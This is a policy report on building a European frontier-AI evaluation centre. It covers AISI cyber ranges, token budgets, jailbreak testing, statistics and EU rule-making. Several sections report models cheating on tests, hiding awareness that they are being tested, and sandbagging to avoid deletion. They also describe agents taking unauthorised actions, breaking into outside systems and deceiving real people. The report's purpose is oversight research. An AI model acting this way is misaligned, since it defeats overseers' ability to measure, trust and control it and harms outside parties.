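AISI's early tests were mostly "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. These are cheap to run and easy to score, but each tests only a few skills in isolation. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute stopped relying on adapted public challenges and began building its own cyber ranges (simulated networks) because the public challenges were too simple and poorly represented the monitoring a real attacker has to avoid.

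In April 2026 the AI Security Institute used one of these ranges, The Last Ones, to test Claude Mythos Preview. The simulated attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't measure whether it could break in. For the hospital example, testers would need to check that separately, for instance by testing whether the model can write emails that trick staff into giving away their passwords.

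### Bringing out the model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. AISI normally switches off the safeguards against hacking and gives the model tools and a large computing budget. For The Last Ones, the budget was 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. A model that runs out at step 20 fails, even if it would have finished with twice as many tokens.

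The size of this effect varies a lot between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks with much larger budgets than usual. They also let the models submit several answers and summarise their earlier work during very long attempts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, ten times the usual budget raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On a programming test, almost doubling the budget added only 0.3 points.

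All ten models that took AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are minimum estimates of their ability. Newer models also tend to make better use of large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss some of the progress between generations.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, describing the set-up exactly, and comparing old and new models at equal budgets. This would also help a regulator judge who could do the damage, because the score at a small budget is a better guide to what a lone amateur could do, and the score at a large budget is a better guide to what a government could do.

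### AISI's results in 2026

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which completed the same range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

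| Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 (a twelfth run was cut short) |
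| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional research company, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). A security company helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had not planted a route for the attacker to find. Two OpenAI models still found one in every run they completed.

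The attacks were also cheap. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

A mistake in a router's settings made the range easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test models from one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

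The ranges also leave out much of what a real attacker would face. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an attack, and AISI had to turn off some of Windows's built-in defences for technical reasons. Zero Energy also lacks the cloud services, real users and forgotten old machines found in most companies. Some of these gaps make the simulated attack easier than a real one, but the lack of users and old machines may make it harder, because users can be tricked and old machines often have known flaws.

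A perfect score on Zero Energy therefore doesn't mean that the model could break into every hospital. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, but he said the test did not show that they could evade a capable security team.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. This would make the tests more realistic but more expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were. A centre would have to test each model against several teams of defenders, or it might rate a model as strong only because the defenders were weak.

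### Comparing models with people

A success rate is more informative if we know how hard the task is for a person. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its smaller hacking tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. It then worked out the length of task, measured in expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every eight months, slightly less than a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

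There is little evidence on the newest models because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

It did so with only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this budget low because with more tokens the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time. Low-budget tests are good for tracking a trend but bad at showing the worst a model can do, so a European centre would also need to run tests with larger budgets.

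### Testing the safeguards

A test with the safeguards off measures what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its protections. Testers also have to find out how hard those protections are to get round. They usually look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that makes a model answer almost any forbidden request.

AISI's testers took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A centre should therefore insist on testing the version that the company releases, and on testing again after a major update.

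Safeguards have improved. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But AISI still found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The time is only a rough measure of the effort an attacker needs, because it depends on the testers' skill and an attacker using a published method may need only a few minutes.

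### How much can ten attempts prove?

Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards for any model that takes over a test network in more than 25% of attempts. A centre runs ten attempts and the model succeeds three times. The measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could be well below 25%.

A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate this uncertainty. If p is the measured rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

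(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For three successes in ten attempts, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 30 successes in 100, it is about 22% to 40%. Both intervals include the 25% limit, so neither result shows whether the model is over it. If the measured rate stayed at 30%, the centre would need about 290 attempts before the whole interval was above 25%.

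If the rule simply compared the measured rate with 25%, ten attempts would often give the wrong answer. A model with a true rate of 20% would trigger the rule about 32% of the time, by succeeding at least three times. A model with a true rate of 35% would fail to trigger it about 26% of the time. With 100 attempts, these error rates would fall to about 9% and 2%.

The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts and what happens when the interval includes the 25% limit. The lower end of the interval should be above the limit if the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, and the upper end should be below it if the company has to prove that the model is safe.

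GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168 per run, so 290 attempts would cost about $49,000, a small sum for a public laboratory. But all of them would be on the same network, and a model might do well only because its training happened to cover that network's software. Ten attempts on each of 29 different networks would be much more informative, though building that many would take years at AISI's pace. When AISI estimates task length, it calculates the uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the repeated runs, and a European centre should do the same.

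The same caution applies to AISI's results. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six of ten, but the confidence intervals overlap (11% to 60% and 31% to 83%), so those attempts alone are weak evidence that the model improved. The evidence is stronger because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first could not.

### Biology, loss of control and manipulation

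Testing whether a model can help someone make a real pathogen would be too dangerous, so testers use safer substitutes, such as difficult questions about laboratory work or harmless experiments that need similar skills. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking, and draws on work with more than 30 systems. According to Computer Weekly, some of these systems did better than PhD-level researchers in tests of scientific knowledge. A high score is a warning, but making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. An uplift study in which beginners do harmless laboratory work would be better evidence.

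To assess the risk of loss of control, testers have to learn what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models working as programmers sabotage AI safety research.

Anthropic's Siren test gives a model a routine job and leaves something useful just outside the area where it is supposed to work. In more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked outside that area or tried to go there 21% to 32% of the time (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026)). When the instructions described the boundary and the rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. The wording of the instructions can therefore matter more than the choice of model, and a centre would have to publish that wording with the score.

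Manipulation is harder to test because the harm depends on how people react, often over many conversations. A good experiment would measure people's beliefs or decisions before and after they talk to a model, and compare the changes with those in people who talked to a human or to nobody. AISI has published a narrower test, RealityTest, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It covers speech and text in five languages, but the EU has 24 official languages, and a model that discloses this in English may not do so in Latvian.

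Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests with only one question may not show how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first but comply when the user rephrases it or gradually changes the subject. Anthropic's remedy is to test whole conversations.

### Models that cheat

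Models often cheat on tests, which can make their scores invalid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat in some hacking tests. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the software that ran the test.

The institute's staff read the records of attempts before publishing results, and they use another AI model to search for cheating on a larger scale. They found that asking a model about its own cheating was unreliable. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often contained no trace of it.

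Cheating also seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. AISI thinks training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental solution than checking for cheating, but that is mainly a job for developers. Checking takes time, so a European centre should plan for it and refuse to publish any score it has not had time to verify.

### Models that suspect a test

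A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

This figure is alarming but hard to interpret on its own. If a model classifies nearly every conversation as a possible test, including real ones, it can't use that classification to behave well only during tests. The centre would need to know how often the model does the same in ordinary use.

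Models also don't always mention that they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. It also describes a model that worked out the right answers but deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, so this problem can affect tests of ability too. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, warns that a model that recognises tests and can deceive people may seem harmless until its release.

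It is more useful to know whether the suspicion changes what a model does. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for barely estimating whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and calls on it to measure and publish the effect.

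OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, surprisingly, models that thought a lot about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Such tests may therefore be reasonably good at ranking models but poor at predicting how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI's remedies are to keep making the tests more realistic and to compare the results with behaviour in real use. An outside centre would need the company's data to make that comparison.

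### Tests that reach real systems

In 2026 several tests affected people who had no part in them. Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems, and in September it disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January. In all four, the company told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

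Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth case because they didn't include some tests with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A centre that doesn't keep complete records of its tests might never learn that one had gone beyond its test environment.

Before its accident in July, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

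The agents were active from 25 to 28 July. AISI stopped them within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but it noticed the traffic only through its general security monitoring. It is now introducing stricter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that every task has a proper solution. Open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

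A centre can learn a lot from testing models without internet access. When AISI ran the Zero Energy test this way, the two newest models succeeded every time. Cutting off the internet does make a test less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools, but a centre should still need a specific reason to allow access.

### What the centre would have to research itself

A European centre could borrow much of its software, because AISI has released parts of its evaluation system, including the Inspect toolkit, for anyone to use. The tests are harder to share because models can look up solutions that are on the internet or learn them in training, so the centre would need private tests of its own.

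The centre would also have to replace its ranges quickly. If it built one at a time and each took five months, it would often have nothing hard enough for the latest model. It should work on several at once and base some of them on the networks that European hospitals and power companies use, including their cloud services, old machines and staff who respond to alarms.

The centre would have to learn elicitation by doing it. The best prompts and tools can change with each model, and a team that relied on the developer's advice would have trouble noticing poor advice. The centre should also repeat some older tests with new methods, to find out by how much the original results underestimated the models' capabilities.

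The centre would also have to work out how test scores relate to real danger. Haigh could estimate what the newest models might do to British companies because the NCSC knows how those companies usually protect themselves. The centre would need similar information from ENISA and national cybersecurity agencies, preferably covering a representative sample of organisations. It would also need trials with human participants. These are too slow to repeat for every model, so it could run one or two a year and check whether its faster tests had predicted the results.

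The centre could leave some research to others. Developers are much better placed to train models not to cheat, so the centre could concentrate on checking whether the training worked.

The Commission's planned evaluation capacity will need some staff who study loss of control, even if it tests only cybersecurity, because the agents that tried to deceive real people in July did so during a hacking test.

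## How would test results become requirements?

In the EU, a test result would gain legal weight mainly through the Code of Practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter breaks the AI Act's broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks into steps that a company can follow and the AI Office can check.

### From a risk to a release decision

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the process for companies that sign the safety chapter. A company has to complete it at least once before it puts a model on the market:

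1. The company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, such as risks to public health, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out the paths to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
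3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks it must use risk tiers, which are levels it has defined mainly by what a model can do.
4. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards or restricts the model, and then repeats the assessment. It may continue developing or releasing the model only once it has found the risks acceptable.

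For hacking, a company might define the first tier as helping an expert work faster, the second as taking over a poorly protected network without human help, and the third as doing the same to a well-protected one. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can already do. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier would trigger and estimate when its models will reach the next tier.

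The decision must include a safety margin, in case the tests missed some of the model's ability, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. If the second tier began at a 50% success rate and the model scored 45%, a cautious company would treat the model as second-tier. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report includes the reasons the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office doesn't approve the report and might not receive it until the day of release. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one immediately.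 The company normally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, which requires the external evaluations, allows two exceptions. A company can skip them for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Under Measure 7.4, it must attach any available reports from external evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators, or justify not having any. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies could use the second exception as an excuse to skip the evaluations. A European centre with free capacity would make that much harder.

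### Who has signed, and what signing changes

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. Meta had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Most of the signatories don't build frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that the safety chapter concerns only 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

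The European Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *General FAQ*. Other companies might, for instance, compare their own measures with the Code's to show that they comply with the Act, and they can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. But Samwald and colleagues specify that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

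### Six ways to change what companies must do

New evidence can change companies' duties by six routes:

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the Code | Independent experts wrote the first version; the Commission judges whether a code is adequate, taking account of the AI Board's opinion | About nine months for the first version; a review at least every two years | Companies that sign the new version |
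| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Probably a few months | Nobody directly, but they show how the Commission will apply the law |
| Harmonised standards | European standards organisations, at the Commission's request | Usually years | Nobody, but the law presumes that a company following one complies |
| Delegated acts on classification | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Several months, including at least three for objections | Every provider |
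| Implementing acts | The Commission, after a vote by national officials | About eight months for the 2026 act on evaluations | Every provider |
| Decision about a single model | The Commission | Possibly days for a request, much longer for a fine | One provider |

A revised Code would be the obvious place for a new safety requirement, and the first two-year review is due by July 2027. But the Commission can only invite the signatories to sign the new text, and some may refuse if it is much stricter. The original Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the Union. The European Parliament and Council of the EU removed that option in July 2026, so the Commission can no longer extend the Code to companies like Meta this way. Under Article 56 of the Act, the Commission can still impose common rules on all providers if the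 AI Office finds the Code inadequate, but that would be awkward because the Commission has already confirmed that the Code is adequate.

Some changes don't need a new text. The Code requires tests that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond what most companies already do. If a centre publishes a clearly better way of bringing out a model's hacking ability, signatories should match it in their next full assessment. A company may also have to update the Model Report of a model already on sale if a major improvement in test methods suggests that the old assessment was materially wrong. A company could still argue that one laboratory's new method isn't yet the state of the art, so a centre would have more influence if others had repeated its results.

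Commission guidelines could settle that sort of argument. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the law means, but signatories have agreed to read the safety chapter together with the AI Office's guidance. The Office also explains its views less formally in a taskforce of signatories. In July it told them that they should use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Such a clause lets a company accept more risk from its own models because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. If every company relied on one, a single careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

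Harmonised standards have more legal force than the Code. Article 55 of the Act lets companies rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is available. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the duties it covers. But no such standard exists for frontier models. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, reports that the European standards organisations are working mainly on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Even that work needed exceptional measures to speed it up. The July amendment requires the Commission to request more standards, but these are also for high-risk systems.

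Christoph suggests starting with a standard format for results, which would require much less agreement than a standard test. Every report would list the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the dangers covered. Companies could keep using different tests, but the AI Office could tell whether a low score came from a safe model or from a weak attempt to find the danger.

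The Commission can use delegated acts to change which models the strictest rules cover, but not what those rules require. If a centre found that models trained with a tenth of the threshold's computing power could take over company networks, the Commission could lower the threshold. Every company with a model above the new threshold would then have the same duties as the largest developers.

An implementing act adds detail to a law. The recent one on evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took a long time for a procedural document. The Commission was already preparing it in December 2025, according to MLex's *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission*. In April, when a draft was out for comment, the industry association CCIA Europe used its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and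 proceedings* (2026) to ask for "significant improvements". The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August, eight days after enforcement began.

The regulation considerably strengthens decisions about individual models. When the AI Office evaluates a model, it can demand the same access that the company's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the company could watch the test and prepare its next model for it.

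In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a first indication that the company has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A company might challenge such an order in court by arguing that the Act lets the Commission use this kind of regulation only to set out procedures. A fine takes longer because the company has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings.

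### A worked example: models that attack hospitals alone

Suppose a European centre tests five models on 12 simulated hospital networks. Each attack starts with one employee's stolen password, and the model has to take over the network and destroy the backups without human help. With their safeguards switched off, two of the models succeed in almost half of their attempts, although no model had succeeded a year earlier.

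The centre would publish how it defined the attack, the tools and computing budget it gave the models, the success rates and their uncertainty, the cost of an attack, and the defences that stopped the models most often. It would also report how hard the safeguards were to bypass, but keep the networks and the successful attacks secret. If its agreements with the companies allowed it, the centre would give the AI Office more detail, including the records of individual attempts.

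The AI Office could then do several things at once, without any new rule:

- It could send the finding to every signatory. Suppose one of the two companies had written in its Model Report that its model could complete such an attack only with an expert's help. The finding undermines that argument, so the Code requires the company to reassess the risk and update the report within a "reasonable" time.
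- It could ask the same company for a much larger sample of records from its own hacking tests, to find out why they had missed the danger.
- If the other company had not signed the Code, the Office could send it a binding request under Article 91, asking which tests it had run, with what budget, and what prevents criminals from using the model in this way.
- It could open an evaluation under Article 92 and repeat the test with the company's final safeguards switched on.

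If the evaluation confirmed a serious risk, the Commission could order the company to reduce it. The company might commit to limiting the model's full hacking ability to security teams it had vetted, and the Commission could make that commitment binding.

The centre's own staff would be a natural choice for the Article 92 evaluation, but when the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contract the expert has had with the company, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The more work the Commission's planned evaluation capacity did for developers, the harder it would be for the AI Office to use its testers to evaluate one of those developers' models. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, though, so the Commission could still appoint someone who had not worked on that company's models.

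The AI Office could not order all companies to run the centre's test, or stop them from releasing a model that succeeds in more than 25% of attempts. Both rules would need a revised Code for signatories and, for other companies, common rules in an implementing act, which are possible only if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. A harmonised standard could specify how many networks to use, how much computing power to allow and how to count a partial success. The Union would have to amend the AI Act to make companies wait for official approval before every release.

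The fast routes therefore apply to individual companies, while the slow ones set limits for all of them. If the centre published its finding in December 2026, the first requests could go out before the end of the month. A revised Code might be ready in the summer of 2027 if work began immediately, but a standard would probably not be ready before 2028. A limit designed for one generation of models would therefore often come into force during a later one. To avoid this, a revised Code should describe the dangerous ability, such as taking over a hospital's network unaided, and leave the choice of test to guidance that the Office can update.

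### Can requirements be purely scientific?

Suppose the centre then estimates that an unrestricted release of one of these models would lead to about four additional successful attacks on European hospitals each year, while defenders who used the model to find and fix flaws would prevent about three. More research could improve both estimates, but the benefits and harms would still fall on different people. Large hospitals with security teams would probably become safer and small ones more vulnerable. Somebody has to decide whether that is fair, and whether the model's other uses justify a net increase of about one attack a year.

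People also make political choices before there is a test result to judge. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. In a test of its abilities, the model sometimes refused to do a dangerous task, so the testers couldn't tell whether it was capable of the task. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes.

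Such a choice can change the result substantially. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, fails in 50 and refuses in 30. Its success rate is 20% if refusals count as failures, about 29% if the testers leave them out, and 50% if they count as successes. Under a rule with a 25% limit, the model would pass by the first method and fail by the other two. OpenAI's method is the most cautious because it reduces the chance of missing a danger, at the risk of overestimating one. But a company that weighs those two errors differently could defend another method.

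Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra after reporting that monitoring the model's written reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's good behaviour as the safeguard and said it would accept no further decline in monitoring. A better test could measure how much the monitoring had deteriorated, but it could not determine what level of deterioration is acceptable.

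### Who should set the thresholds?

Companies currently make most of these choices, including their own risk tiers and safety margins. An earlier draft of the Code included performance indicators, but the third draft removed them and asked companies to define their own criteria, according to LexisNexis (2025). Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore put them in different tiers, and both could claim to follow the Code. A company under pressure from competitors also has a reason to set a threshold just above the ability of its next model.

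The Code limits this freedom by requiring the tiers to be "appropriate". The company also has to justify them to the AI Office and explain any later changes. The Office can challenge a weak justification, but to do that well it needs its own view of what sensible tiers would be. A centre that had tested all the leading models could tell the Office that one company's second tier corresponds to another's third.

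Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office own a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which a company has to make a value judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. One entry might cover how the company counts refusals in tests of ability. Each company would record its choice and the principle behind it, but the taxonomy wouldn't prescribe which choice to make. The Office could then compare companies, notice which ones regularly make unusual choices, and ask them why. She wants the next revision of the Code to include the taxonomy.

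The Office can already obtain some of this information. The Code requires signatories to keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and hand it over on request. The taxonomy would mainly make the answers comparable and easier for outsiders to see, since companies now have to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The taxonomy would also be cheap, and a first version could use documents that companies have already published. But disclosure doesn't make a model safer unless somebody acts on it. If a company explained that it accepts a high risk, the Office would still have to decide whether to allow that. Companies may also learn to give the same bland answers, as often happens with compulsory disclosure.

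There is a good case for leaving companies some freedom while test methods are immature. If the EU had based a rule on AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, the rule would already need replacing. A compulsory test also gives companies a reason to train their models for it, which makes the score less informative. Companies know their own models best, so they may find dangers an official test would miss. Samwald and colleagues recognise that the most effective methods are still developing, and would let companies use alternatives that work at least as well. Martino Lena also thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target for such a fast-moving technology.

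These arguments are much stronger for letting companies choose the test than for letting them choose the acceptable risk. Nobody yet knows the best way to measure whether a model can shut down a hospital, so several companies trying different methods may learn more than one official test would. But technical knowledge gives a developer no special authority to decide how many additional attacks hospitals should tolerate, and the developer profits from the release. The Commission could therefore leave the method to the company and set the burden of proof itself. For the most serious harms, for example, it could require the company to show that even the upper end of its risk estimate is below an agreed limit. The centre could estimate the consequences of several limits. The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament, would then choose one and defend it in public.

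## How could the centre get access to models and stay independent of the companies?

A European centre would need agreements with developers to test models before release, because the Commission's powers are strongest once a model is on sale in Europe. It would also need a budget and publication rights that no developer could take away. These needs conflict, since a company that is free to refuse access can bargain over what the centre publishes.

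### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses the same interface as a paying customer, sending prompts and reading the answers. This shows what the public could get from the model, and the company reveals nothing it doesn't already sell. But if the model fails a test, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the skill or is deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). The non-profit evaluator METR had this problem with OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, quotes METR's warning that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", and concludes that METR would have needed access to the model's internal reasoning to detect sandbagging.

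The next level of access is a version with fewer safeguards, which lets evaluators see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, argues that evaluators need both this version and the one the company plans to release. The security risk is considerable, because anyone who stole an evaluator's password could use the model to help with hacking, and it would rarely refuse.

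At the third level, evaluators can read the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working on a problem, and examine its internal workings. The reasoning may reveal that the model gave a wrong answer on purpose. Measurements of its internal activity can sometimes show that it suspects it is being tested, even if it never writes this. But rivals could train their own models on a large collection of reasoning records, and anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Evaluators can avoid holding a copy of the weights by running their analysis on the company's computers, but they then have to trust those computers.

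Training records and interviews with staff show how a model came to behave as it does and whether the company followed its own safety procedures. They also contain some of the company's most valuable trade secrets. Evaluators with this level of access need to know enough to notice when information is missing. When METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, they planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

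Evaluators get the deepest access when they are permanently embedded in the company. They can watch it train a model, see what it does with models it never releases, and compare its promises with its daily practice. But one disloyal or careless embedded evaluator could leak far more than a tester with access to one model, and evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them.

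A centre wouldn't need the deepest access for every question. It could use the public interface alone to test whether a teenager can get help with a cyberattack, but it would need access to a company's logs and staff to check the company's claim that it monitors all its internal agents.

### Access by agreement

AISI and CAISI get their access through voluntary agreements. The American centre's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, covered testing before and after release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that in the first joint British and American test, jailbreaks could make an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet give answers its safeguards should have prevented. The institutes published this result, so centres that rely on voluntary access can still publish unfavourable findings.

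On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its two earlier ones. Jordamøn (2026) adds in *LLMs on Lockdown* that CAISI reported completing more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI got this extensive access without the power to demand it. But the White House was then considering compulsory testing before release, which one of the president's economic advisers compared to the approval of new drugs. Companies may have signed partly to influence or avoid a compulsory system.

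Agreements suit unreleased models because the company's engineers can explain how to run them and fix technical problems quickly. But the company decides which model to share and when. In May, for example, OpenAI offered Europe its cybersecurity model, but Anthropic was not yet sharing Mythos.

A European centre should ask for one agreement covering every frontier model a developer plans to sell in Europe, instead of negotiating each time. The agreement could specify which versions the centre receives, how many weeks before release it receives them, and how much computing power it gets. The developer could still withdraw, but it would have to do so openly, so the AI Office would know.

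### Access by law

The July 2026 regulation on proceedings allows the AI Office to demand any of these levels of access in an Article 92 evaluation. The European Commission has to specify the technical means and the deadline in each decision. It can also set a minimum connection speed. This matters because if a model processed only 100 tokens a second, one attempt with AISI's budget of 100 million tokens would take more than 11 days.

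Uuk welcomed the broad access powers in the draft but asked for seven improvements. The Commission made at least one, on conflicts of interest. The final text requires independent experts to declare their interests, which the draft did not.

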